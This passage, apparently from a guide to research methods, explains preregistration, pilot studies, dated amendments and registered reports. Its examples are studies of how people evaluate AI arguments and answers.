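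Researchers can still run such analyses after registering a study, but they must present the results as less certain. Recchia and colleagues had also registered a related prediction, that reading both arguments would make people better at following the AI when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong. That test was not significant (*p* = 0.48), so the exploratory finding needs a new study to confirm it. Costello and colleagues looked for their unexpected pattern again in their fourth experiment, which used different AI models, and found it.

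In a pilot study, researchers can try several outcome measures, time limits and statistical models on a small set of outputs, then register the most useful ones and test them on new questions and new raters. They should not add the pilot data to the main study, because they chose the analysis partly for how it performed on those data.

Dated amendments help when a problem appears after the plan is filed. Naboulsi found that 45 legal questions broke the study's own rule on publication dates, replaced them with a random draw from the same pool, and kept the original file so that others could compare the two. Such an amendment is nearly as convincing as the original plan if researchers file it before they see results by arm, but if they file it afterwards, it only documents an exploratory decision. Having many amendments also makes a study hard to follow, and Naboulsi's had at least 14.

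A registered report goes further than preregistration by having a journal review the plan before the researchers collect data. If the journal approves the plan, it agrees to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow it. Reviewers might have caught Recchia and colleagues' misspecified model or asked Liu and colleagues to define their attention check. The agreement also makes it easier to publish a finding that two training procedures do not differ. But review can take months, during which the models being tested may go out of date, so this format suits lasting questions about training methods better than quick comparisons of the newest models.
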